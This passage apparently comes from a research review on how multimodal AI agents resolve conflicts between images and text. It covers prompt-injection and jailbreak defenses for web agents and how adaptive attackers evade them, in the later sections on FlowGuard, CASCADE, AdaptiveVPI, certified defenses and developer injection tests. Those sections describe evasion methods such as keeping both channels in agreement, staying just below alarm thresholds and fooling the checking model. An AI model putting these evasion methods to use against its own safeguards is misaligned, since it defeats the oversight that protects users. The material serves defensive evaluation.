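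An average weight also doesn't show how a model answered on any single trial. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A model with an average image weight of 0.3 may therefore have copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. It would then lose the precision gained by combining the two, as a person does when switching between senses.

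Switching can be consistent with the finding by Barua and colleagues that models blend evidence. A model may combine evidence from both channels to give each possible answer a probability, then output the most likely one. If the two most likely answers are the number in the text and the number in the image, the output will usually be one of them rather than a value in between.

### Results on newer commercial models

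Most of the graded measurements come from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because commercial services often do not expose the probabilities that the methods need. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) include two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and six open models that they could measure in more detail. Neither commercial model is among the strongest models of late 2026.

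Ghosh and colleagues degraded either the image or the text and measured how far each model's preference moved towards the clean one. In one set of tests, the image and text contained different arithmetic problems, and five of the six open models moved much further when the text was degraded than when the image was. In the other set, a chart and a written report gave different answers to the same question, and all six models moved further when the chart was degraded. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's preference shifted by 0.02 on one arithmetic benchmark when the image was degraded and by 1.98 when the text was. On the chart tests, it shifted by 2.75 when the chart was degraded and by 1.51 when the report was.

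GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern on the charts, judging by their written answers. GPT-5.6-Luna also matched the open models on arithmetic. The reversal remained after a correction for how much accuracy each model lost with the degraded channel alone, which was needed because blurring a picture and scrambling letters may not do equal damage. It also remained when pictures of tables replaced the charts, so its cause is still unclear. The newer models respond to legibility, but a designer cannot assume that they respond by the right amount, or by the same amount on a different task.

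Larger models seem to do somewhat better. In Deng and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-NeXT followed false text about photos 86% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 34 billion. Qwen3-VL's slope in the marker task roughly doubled between the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions. Neither comparison shows whether the trend continues in models many times larger.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

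Xie and Alanwar also tested two robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and replaced the instruction with one for another task the robot could do in the same scene.

In one group of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so the robot could identify the task only from the instruction. When the instruction was swapped, the OpenVLA-OFT policy carried out the new one 97% of the time. In another group, each task had its own layout of objects, so the layout alone had been enough to identify the task in training. There the same type of policy carried out the swapped instruction at most 1% of the time and instead did the task that went with the layout. It succeeded at that task just as often when the instruction was gibberish.

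The other policy, π0.5, also obeyed 97% of swapped instructions in the first group. In the second group, where the instruction conflicted with the layout's usual task, it still gave the instruction some weight, completing the instructed task in 28% of trials, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

OpenVLA-OFT ignored instructions that were perfectly legible, so reliability weighting can't explain the failure. Xie and Alanwar suggest that a model can learn to ignore a channel entirely if it adds no information in training. They tried to cause this directly by painting a coloured square that identified the task onto every training image, expecting the policy to rely on the square and neglect the instruction. The policy still obeyed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% without the square, perhaps because the model had already learned to use instructions before this training began.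 The explanation fits the differences between groups of tasks but has not passed a causal test.

This matters for agents because a page's text and screenshot rarely conflict in training data that nobody has tampered with. A model can therefore do well in training while using only one of them, and its developers may not find out which one until the two disagree.

### Do models register a conflict internally?

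A model that follows the wrong channel may have missed the conflict, or it may have represented both sides and answered from one. To distinguish these cases, Hua and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a model. After the early layers, their probes could recover both what the photo showed and what the caption said, whichever one the model reported. Another probe, trained to tell matching photo-caption pairs from mismatched ones, approached 100% accuracy in the final layers.

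All four models therefore contained the information needed for a consistency check, but as Hua and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the models use it. A model's accuracy was instead correlated, at 0.94, with how distinctly its last layer represented the requested channel compared with the other one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also read off the answer each model would have given at successive layers. When one channel was much more certain than the other, the model settled on its answer early. Near the balance point, the leading answer switched back and forth between the text's and the image's. The number of switches might indicate conflict, but only when the two channels are evenly matched, because a confident false label would cause few switches.

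*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) set images against what models already know rather than against a passage of text, so it bears only indirectly on conflict between channels. Ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters saw objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and sometimes answered "yellow". The researchers measured how much each model's internal response to the altered picture differed from its response to an ordinary one. In eight of the ten models, the size of this difference varied by less than 10% between cases where the model favoured "blue" in the end and cases where it favoured "yellow". The two exceptions, different sizes of LLaVA-1.5, differed in opposite directions.

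To test whether the image information inside a model affects its answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied the internal state from a run with a yellow banana into a run with the blue one. This changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the image's colour to the usual one. Copying only the image part of the state had nearly the same effect in most models, while copying only the text part had almost none. The models had encoded the blue but lost it when they combined it with their prior about the object's colour, so a sharper camera or a larger screenshot would do little to fix this kind of error.

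### Do they report it?

This internal information helps an agent's user only if it reaches the output. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether models mention a conflict without being asked. Each of its 8,000 examples had an image, a sound and a sentence that each indicated a different answer, such as a different animal. The image was either a photo or a picture of a written sentence, and the sound was either a recording or a spoken sentence. No channel was more reliable than the others, so the appropriate response was to point out the disagreement.

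The five models included Gemini 3 Flash and a small version of Gemma 4. In most conditions, fewer than 10% of answers acknowledged the conflict or reported all three signals without choosing. The image's answer was the most common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition. Acknowledgement was most frequent when all three channels contained sentences, as they might when an agent compares a printed label with a page's text. In that condition, the rate was 60% for Qwen2.5-Omni but only 12% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni. Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which Piao and colleagues removed before scoring, so these models may have noticed a conflict in their reasoning without mentioning it in their answers.

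*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) examined models' reasoning by inserting a false statement about an image into it and letting the model continue. In a sample of 3,000 continuations, the models rarely flagged the false claim, whereas text-only models that recover from an inserted error typically point it out. Ignoring the image was not the main cause of the failures. In nine of twelve combinations of model and subject, there was no clear difference in attention to the image between cases where the model adopted the false claim and cases where it recovered. In the other three, attention was 30% to 36% higher when the model recovered.

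## How often do honest inputs disagree?

Models seldom mention a conflict unprompted, so a designer who wants warnings has to add a separate check. The check is useful only if honest inputs rarely set it off, but honest inputs disagree for many ordinary reasons.

A picture often illustrates a text without repeating it, such as when an article about a tax bill carries a portrait of the finance minister. The portrait neither confirms nor contradicts the article. *MMMMM* (2026), a classification scheme for misleading social-media posts, counts a politician's official headshot as illustrative even when the post's claim is false, because the post would deceive people just as well without it. But if a post about a political rally shows a music festival crowd, readers take the photo as evidence of the rally's size. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), on misleading news previews, similarly distinguishes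 images that set a scene from images that suggest the wrong event, person or date. A similarity score does not capture this distinction, because the harmless portrait may well match its text less closely than the festival crowd matches the false claim about the rally.

Jokes depend on mismatch. Someone who captions a picture of a burnt pizza "Chef of the year" isn't deceiving anyone, but the image and text contradict each other as plainly as they might in an attack. Timing also causes mismatches, as when a clock or price ticker changes between two captures of a page.

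### Missing and empty labels

For a web agent, the most common difference between inputs is probably that something on the screen has no description in the page's code. Developers can attach *alternative text* to an image for people who can't see it, and browsers copy this text into the accessibility tree. WebAIM (2025), an organisation that promotes accessible web design, scans a million popular home pages each year for missing descriptions and similar faults. WebAIM's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reported that detectable errors had risen since the previous scan. For each kind of fault, the table gives the share of home pages with at least one instance. The 2026 figures are WebAIM's, as reported in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) and Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026).

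| Fault | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Image without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
| Link without text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button without text | 29.6% | 30.6% |

A check that treated every missing description as a disagreement would therefore flag more than half of these pages. The average home page in 2026 had 66.6 images, and more than a quarter of those images had alternative text that was missing, repetitive or questionable. Nearly half of the images with no alternative text were links, where an agent most needs a label because it has to know where a click leads. Low-contrast text causes the opposite problem because the words are clear in the tree but hard to read in a screenshot.

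Some gaps between the screen and the accessibility tree are deliberate. Developers commonly hide decorative icons from screen readers, which leaves the icons on the screen but removes them from the tree. In 2025, WebAIM found that pages used the setting that hides elements this way an average of 18 times each.

These figures mostly measure missing information rather than contradictions. WebAIM's software can find an image with no description, or with a useless one such as "graphic", but it can't reliably detect when a plausible description is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected mismatched elements from live websites, which shows that honest inputs can contradict each other, but not how often they do. A sensible check would treat a missing label as missing information and raise an alarm only when two labels differ.

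### News photographs with the wrong caption

Researchers have measured honest and false mismatches more carefully in news, where people often reuse a genuine photograph to illustrate a false story. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, built a large test of this from photographs and captions published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Swapping photographs at random made the test too easy. CLIP, the model that compares images with text, picked the right photograph for a caption from five candidates 97% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore searched for plausible wrong photographs in four ways:

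- the photograph most similar to the caption, according to CLIP
- a photograph whose own caption is similar but names different people and places
- a photograph of the same person in a different setting
- a photograph of the same kind of scene from a different event.

The last method paired a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake with a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. Luo and colleagues then filtered the pairs until CLIP, given a caption and both photographs, scored the right one higher only half the time. Each caption appears once with the right photograph and once with the wrong one, so a detector can't use the wording alone to tell whether a pair matches.

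Later systems search the web for evidence. *E-FreeM2* (Phan, Pham and colleagues, 2025) looks up both the photograph and the caption and keeps close matches from reputable outlets. One model compares the caption with this evidence, and a second makes the final decision from that comparison and the photograph. The table compares this system with people, a CLIP-based classifier and SNIFFER, a 2024 system that also uses web evidence.

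| | Overall accuracy | Honest pairs accepted | False pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without web search | 65.6% | 96.2% | 35.0% |
| CLIP classifier | 66.1% | 75.7% | 56.5% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| E-FreeM2 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.7% |

People rarely objected to honest pairs of photographs and captions, but they also accepted most of the false ones. Luo and colleagues tested them on only 200 pairs and asked whether the photograph *could* belong to the caption, which encouraged them to say yes. E-FreeM2 was far better at catching false pairs, but it wrongly flagged about one honest pair in ten.

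Most of E-FreeM2's advantage comes from evidence outside the image-text pair. Its accuracy fell to about 76% without the evidence about the image and 77% without the evidence about the text. When Phan and colleagues stopped filtering out unreliable websites, it fell to 56%, close to guessing. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection* that AI-generated material among the search results could lower leading detectors' performance by more than nine percentage points. These results are consistent with the view that an agent should judge information by its source, because extra evidence helped only when the system was selective about where it came from.

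Honest image-caption pairs can look false for at least two reasons. Luo and colleagues point out that real news often mentions people or things that the photograph doesn't show. For example, a caption may name two speakers at a rally when only one is in the frame. *UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a short, accurate claim leaves most of a busy photograph unexplained. It would be useful to know what share of false alarms comes from each.

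The 90% figure is probably too optimistic for everyday use. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis et al., 2024) showed that a simple detector could do well by measuring how similar the photograph and caption were to each other and to the web evidence, without checking whether the claim was true. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that detectors tend to do poorly on kinds of news they were not trained on.

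Real rumours are harder to classify than constructed ones. Li, Xia and colleagues tested UNMATCH, without any web evidence, on 838 pairs that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false pairs, was 71%. It gave honest pairs an average 39% probability of being false, and 61% when the researchers swapped their photographs. The 39% may be high partly because about three quarters of the pairs in the collection were false, which would make a classifier trained on them more likely to rate any pair as false.

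### What the checks cost honest users

Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard, the detector that compares a model's responses to text and image separately and together. They also measured how much each defense harmed ordinary use. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of harmless questions.

| Questions about | No defense | FlowGuard | MirrorCheck | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
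| Everyday photos | 79.4% | 77.1% | 75.1% | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| Photos taken by blind people | 56.2% | 53.8% | 38.1% | 35.2% | 55.1% |
| Sensitive but harmless subjects | 82.1% | 79.5% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

FlowGuard's false positive rate across the three sets was 2.4%. The rate was 14.5% for detection based only on the model's confidence and 11.2% for detection based only on how predictable its output was.

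The second row shows how a badly designed check can harm blind users, whose photographs are often blurred, badly framed or partly covered. On these photos, CIDER's net loss equaled 37% of the answers that the undefended model got right, compared with 6% on everyday photos. MirrorCheck's losses were 32% and 5%. Yeon and colleagues attribute these losses to errors in reconstructing low-quality images. They used each method's recommended settings, so a threshold adjusted for blurry photos might have done less damage. But a designer who had tested only everyday photos would not have known to adjust it.

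A blind person who asks what is in a photo usually can't check the answer by looking, and may not know why the system refused. FlowGuard did much less harm to this group, although it had learned what is normal from everyday photos. The reason seems to be visual uniqueness, one of its four features. Removing it lowered the detector's AUROC on the blind users' photos by 0.15. Yeon and colleagues still warn that such detectors can disproportionately flag rare but legitimate inputs, and recommend varied reference data and regular audits of false positives.

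Checks on web pages would also burden some users more than others. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, English-language home pages had an average of 40 detectable accessibility errors, Russian ones 85 and Korean ones 86. Shopping sites averaged 71, compared with 51 across all sites. If an agent stops whenever a label is missing, people who shop on Korean websites will find it less useful than people who read English government pages. A blind user might turn to an agent because a site works badly with a screen reader, and the agent would then stop for the same reason. The site's owner may also lose a sale, but can fix the labels.

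### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Because most pages an agent visits are honest, a check with a false positive rate of 2.4% can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack and the check catches 90% of attacks. Among a million pages, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and flag about 24,000 honest pages, so only about one alarm in 268 would be real.

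This changes what an agent should do after an alarm. If one alarm in 268 is real, rather than one in five, the expected loss from ignoring an alarm about the earlier $500 payment falls from $100 to less than $2. Asking the user might still be worthwhile for a single payment, but a user who had seen hundreds of false alarms would probably approve the real one without reading it.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an honest task takes 30 steps and each has an independent 2.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

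1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 52%

An agent that stopped at every alarm would fail to finish about half of its honest tasks. To cut that to 5%, the check would need a false positive rate of about 0.17% per step.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a badly labelled site might set off the check at almost every step and a well-built one might never do so. With the same average rate, fewer than 52% of tasks would then have an alarm, but users of certain sites would get most of the alarms. The 2.4% also comes from questions about photographs, so the rate on web pages could be higher or lower. The share of alarms that are real depends just as much on the attack rate. If one page in 100 contained an attack, as might be true of links in spam email, about 27% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

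### Reducing false alarms

Raising the threshold is the most clearly measured remedy. Yeon and colleagues varied how unusual an input had to be before FlowGuard blocked it.

| False positive rate | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.6% | 12.9% |
| 1.3% | 11.4% |
| 2.4% (default) | 8.2% |
| 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 9.8% | 7.8% |

The default setting's 8.2% attack success rate looks slightly too low. It rises to 9.5% when the detector is made stricter, though a lower threshold should block everything a higher one blocks. The general pattern still suggests that at the 0.1% setting, the million pages would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 24,000, and a 30-step task would have a 3% chance of a false alarm. Attacks would succeed 14.8% of the time instead of 8.2%, which seems a good tradeoff for an agent that mostly visits ordinary websites. Even then, if the check caught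 85 of the 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 13 would be a real attack.

The threshold could also depend on the context. A mismatch between text and picture means less on a page of jokes than on a payment form. This approach requires honest examples from each context, and the losses on blind users' photos show what can happen without them. A detector can also adapt to unfamiliar material. Yang and colleagues trained theirs to rely on features that different kinds of news share, and to keep adjusting during use. It beat earlier detectors in most of their tests on unfamiliar news. Context therefore seems worth taking into account, though a web agent faces more varied material than news captions.

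Another option is to check only before actions with serious consequences. If three of the 30 steps involve paying, sending or deleting something, checking only those steps reduces the chance of a false alarm from 52% to 7%, or to 0.3% with the stricter threshold. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the agent can tell which steps are serious. A false message that the agent reads at step 5 can still determine whom it pays at step 30, when the payment page itself may be consistent. The final check would therefore have to compare both the channels on that page with each other and the payment with the user's original request.

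Comparing specific facts, instead of the overall meaning of a picture and a text, should help when an honest pair matches only loosely. UNMATCH finds the best-matching part of the photograph for each word, and the best-matching word for each part of the photograph. Balanced accuracy was only slightly higher with these local comparisons (71.1%) than with overall meaning alone (69.3%), and results varied by more than one point between runs. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a method that collects evidence of agreement and evidence of conflict separately. The method found more small, local conflicts than a model fine-tuned directly for the task, and still raised few false alarms on the honest controls.

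A check can also allow for details that a picture doesn't show. *MERIT* (2025), a system for detecting misinformation, uses a model to grade the match between a photograph and a headline as true, partial or false. A confident "partial" means the photograph shows the right subject but not every detail, so a minister's portrait need not count as conflicting with a headline about the minister. Agents may have an easier task than news detectors, because an amount, a recipient or a button's label has a definite value that should match across two channels. But there is no equally clear standard for how closely a product's photo should resemble its description.

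Checking again before stopping works well against brief errors. If false alarms on the first and second checks were independent, only 0.06% of honest steps would fail both, and fewer than 2% of 30-step tasks would be interrupted. But some causes persist, such as a missing label, and can trigger the same false alarm again. If half of the false alarms recur, the rate falls only to 1.2% per step, and about 30% of tasks are still interrupted. Yeon and colleagues tested a longer check of the same input, using the first three tokens of the model's answer instead of one. It caught 2.1% of the attacks that the shorter check had missed and took three times as long, but they did not measure its effect on false alarms.

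The results with web evidence suggest that consulting a different source is more informative, but it is slower. E-FreeM2 takes about 13 seconds per pair, so an agent that ran a similar check at every step would add more than six minutes to a 30-step task. If it ran the check only after an alarm, at a false positive rate of 2.4%, the average honest task would take about nine seconds longer. A web search can establish where a news photograph came from, but it can't confirm private information such as the total in somebody's shopping basket.

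## Can an attacker who knows the check avoid it?

False alarms are worth tolerating only if a check stops attacks, and most published figures on how well checks do this come from attacks that were not designed to evade them. For example, FlowGuard's average attack success rate of 8.2% comes from jailbreaks that other researchers had already published.

The attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is an average, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can then reuse it. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 known attacks, so the attack success rate is 5%. An attacker who learns which five get through can use just those, and the rate rises towards 100%.

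### A history of broken defenses

Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that the enemy knows how a system works. Machine learning researchers had to relearn this. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all ten by adapting their attacks. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues did the same to thirteen defenses published at leading conferences. Their designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

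In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defenses that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defenses are meant to keep an agent focused on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

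Nasr and colleagues also explain why good tests are hard to automate. Simple programs find harmful pixel changes far better than people do, but experts still find better attacks on language models than programs do. A multimodal agent is vulnerable to both kinds of attack, so a test of its defenses needs programs to alter the pixels and people to devise deceptive content. None of the twelve defenses in the study compares an image with text, so the study gives reason to distrust fixed tests of checks that do, but it doesn't show directly that those checks fail.

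### Weaknesses to test for

The most obvious way to evade a check between channels is to keep the channels in agreement. *MobileInject* did this on phones by getting the same content into both the screenshot and the text. In another case, described in Li and colleagues' survey of robot safety, false lidar signals compromised all eight perception systems tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera, and existing defenses did not detect them. Evaluators can test for this weakness only if they let the attacker change both channels together.

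Harm can also come from something the check doesn't compare. In Xu's desktop tests, a transparent layer caught the agent's click while the two screenshots stayed the same. Li and colleagues cite an attack that changed only when a car's lidar data arrived. Delaying the data by a single frame cut a standard accuracy score for 3D detection by 88.5%. Evaluators should therefore list what determines the outcome of an action, such as the address behind a button or the recipient of a payment, and find out which of these the check never reads.

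An attack may also stay just below the alarm threshold. In the earlier button example, a gap of more than 13.4 pixels set off the alarm, and fusion gave the tree a weight of 0.8. An attacker who controls the tree and can predict the agent's reading of the screenshot could place the button 13 pixels from that reading. The alarm would not go off, and fusion would put the button about 10 pixels from where the screenshot shows it. Without the check, the attacker could move it any distance. A check that an attacker can evade therefore still limits the damage when harm grows with the gap. It helps less when a small difference, such as an extra digit in a payment, does great harm.

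Finally, the attacker can fool the check itself. Many checks rely on neural networks, which have the same kinds of weakness as the agent they protect. Li and colleagues describe image changes that made a VLM overlook safety instructions still in its prompt. If the check and the agent use the same model, an input that fools one may well fool the other, so evaluators should attack the two together.

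### Attacks designed to evade FlowGuard

Yeon and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on FlowGuard, their own detector, which flags inputs with an anomaly score above 0.5. In the main test, the attacker knew how FlowGuard worked and had full access to the model it protected. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping FlowGuard's four features close to their average for honest inputs. The table shows the results as the attacker gave more weight to stealth. The success rates were apparently measured before FlowGuard blocked anything.

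| Weight on stealth | Attack success rate | Average anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

AUROC stayed at or above 0.78 until the stealth requirement became strict enough to make the attack fail. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attack cannot both succeed and stay hidden. This is a good sign for FlowGuard, because a harmful answer seems to require the kind of shift in probabilities that FlowGuard measures.

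The test is weaker than it looks, though. With a weight of 1, the average score of 0.61 is above the 0.5 threshold, but some attacks may have scored below 0.5 and still succeeded. An attacker would keep only those, so the important figure is the share of attempts that both succeeded and scored below 0.5, which can't be calculated from the averages. The last two settings are also far apart. If the success rate and average score both changed steadily between them, about 12% of attacks would still succeed when the average score reached the threshold.

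The attack also aimed for the centre of the region that FlowGuard treats as normal. An input only has to fall somewhere inside that region to avoid detection, so aiming for the centre probably lowers the attack's success rate more than necessary. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that the attack minimized the distance to the centre and not the anomaly score. The score comes from decision trees, so it has no gradient for an attack to follow, but the search and reinforcement-learning methods that Nasr and colleagues used don't need one.

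The other test examined whether an attacker could avoid the check by making both channels agree. For 200 harmful requests, the researchers tuned the image and the text separately so that each pushed the model towards the same compliant opening. FlowGuard reduced the success rate of these attacks from 86.4% with no defense to 11.2%. Average synergy, the drop in uncertainty when the model has both inputs, was +0.42 for matching honest inputs and −0.31 for the attacks. In the attacks, the two channels agreed on the most likely first word, but combining them still made the model less certain.

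This shows that agreement on one word isn't enough to evade FlowGuard. However, the researchers tuned each channel while leaving the other unaltered, and didn't tune either against the detector. An attacker who tuned both channels together and tried to keep synergy positive would be a harder test.

### Attacks designed to evade CASCADE

CASCADE, which looks for poisoned picture–caption pairs in training data, also did well in a test by its designers. Chen and colleagues weakened its first stage with a trigger that made poisoned pictures resemble the target category more closely, and its second stage by varying the false captions. AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.958 with the new trigger alone, and to 0.939 with the most varied captions. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE then had to flag 11.4% of clean pairs instead of 5.8%.

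BadCLIP, an existing attack that was not designed to evade CASCADE, evaded it better than these custom-made attacks did. Against BadCLIP, the detector's AUROC was 0.936, and catching every poisoned pair required flagging 15.4% of clean ones. The custom-made attacks are therefore probably not close to the strongest possible.

Chen and colleagues suggest that CASCADE held up because the trigger was tuned for CLIP, while the detector also relies on a separate captioning model that represents pictures somewhat differently. If so, the attack didn't target the part that made CASCADE robust. A better-informed attacker could, because that captioning model is publicly available. A defender could then switch between captioning models, since CASCADE completely blocked four ordinary attacks with each of the five tested.

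### AdaptiveVPI

Defenses did much worse when outsiders tested them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduced AdaptiveVPI, a set of 360 web pages based on ten real sites. Half are for agents that receive only screenshots, and half are for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. On each page, a pop-up makes a harmless-looking request, such as asking the visitor to sign in. The harm comes from its button, which either downloads a file or opens a page that asks for a password or a permission. The button's destination is specified in the page's code but isn't visible on the screen. The agent counts as compromised if it requests the file, types into the login form or grants the permission before the defense intervenes.

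In the fixed version of the test, every defense faced the same pop-ups. In the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defense and could revise each pop-up using the defense's feedback, with at most ten tries per page. The average compromise rate was 91.99% across 11 defense configurations for the agent with both inputs, and 91.87% across 10 for the screenshot-only agent.

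These averages are easy to misread because the agents were compromised about 90% of the time with no defense. Most defenses had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, where the averages were 81% and 78%. The table shows where adapting made a difference. "Both" means the agent with a screenshot and an element list.

| Defense | What it uses | Both: fixed | Both: adaptive | Screenshot: fixed | Screenshot: adaptive |
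|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD (larger version) | task, screenshot, page code | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | task, screenshot, history, next action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | worked examples in the agent's prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Three sets of written warnings | agent's prompt | 89–94% | 95–97% | 97–99% | 99% |

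SnapGuard seemed to be the best defense until the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from a measure of visual complexity, which plain borders around many of the screenshots happened to trigger, so it was responding to the pages' layout rather than the deception.

DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, was the most effective defense for the agent with both inputs. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with that agent, so part of its protection came from blocking too much. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model as the agent, so the same attack may have been more likely to fool both. In-Context Defense was the most effective for the screenshot-only agent, mainly because its examples show an agent refusing to enter a password.

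WARD's results depend heavily on which fixed attacks are used to test it. It reduced compromise to zero for both agents on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task, but made almost no difference on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages. The attacker only had to avoid stating the harmful purpose on the screen, which required no knowledge of WARD.

WARD is also the only defense in the test designed to read both the screenshot and the page's code. But it classifies pages as malicious or harmless, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe it or any other defense as comparing a button's label with its destination. SnapGuard and DeAction rely on screenshots, and one simpler classifier reads only the page's text. AdaptiveVPI is therefore strong evidence against these particular defenses, but it doesn't test a consistency check between channels. Such a check might have caught many of the pages,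 since a shop's sign-in button would not normally open an unknown site. It would also flag legitimate shops that use another company's login service.

The researchers retrained WARD on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell to zero, but the retrained version flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 77% for the other agent. The comparison uses the rates from the fixed pages, so the attacker apparently had no chance to adapt to the retrained version.

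The attacker had only ten tries per page, so the rates could be higher with a more persistent attacker, though they could also be lower with a more capable agent. On average, pages that had fooled the original agent also compromised agents built on two other open models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, 84% to 95% of the time. The study did not test the leading commercial models.

### Guarantees instead of tests

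A certified defense relies on a proof that covers every attack of a certain size, including ones nobody has thought of, rather than on a record of failed attacks. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first certified defense for models with several channels, which works in three steps.

1. A program picks a small random sample of elements, such as pixels or audio frames, from each channel.
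2. The model answers from that sample alone.
3. The program repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

If an attacker alters only a few elements, most samples contain none of them. Let q be the chance that a sample avoids every altered element in every channel. At worst, each of the remaining samples takes a vote from the leading answer A and gives it to the runner-up B. If p_A and p_B are their shares of the vote, and we ignore small rounding terms, the answer can't change as long as

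p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

Suppose two channels have 10,000 elements each, and each sample takes 100 from each channel. If the attacker alters 10 elements in each channel, q is about 0.82 and the leading answer needs a margin of 36 percentage points. With 20 altered in each, it needs 66 points. A vote of 80% to 15%, a margin of 65 points, is therefore safe against the smaller attack but not guaranteed against the larger one. If the attacker alters more than 34 elements per channel, even a unanimous vote is not enough.

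Wang and colleagues tested the method on finding the road in paired colour and depth images, and on recognizing emotions from video and sound. The method gave stronger guarantees than an extension of a leading single-channel method. Using smaller samples can protect against larger attacks, but it gives the model less information to answer from.

This tradeoff rules the method out for most deception on a screen. A false button of 200 by 50 pixels covers about 1.1% of a 1,280 by 720 screenshot. For any guarantee to hold, each sample could include at most 63 scattered pixels, too few for any model to read a web page. The guarantee also ensures only that an attack won't change the answer, not that the answer is right. If a seller writes a false price into a page from the start, the seller hasn't altered anything, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

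### Results from developers

Companies that sell agents also publish their own injection tests, and recent models do far better in them than the small open models did in AdaptiveVPI. In one browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

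Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. For an agent that operated a computer through its screen, SuperAlign quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that persistent attackers got past the defenses more than half the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded 86% of the time within ten attempts. The lower rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others.

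Newer Claude models quickly became better at resisting prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives a single-attempt attack success rate of about 0.4% for Claude Mythos Preview on computer use. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest agentic safety gains were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although this is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September system card, reports further improvement.

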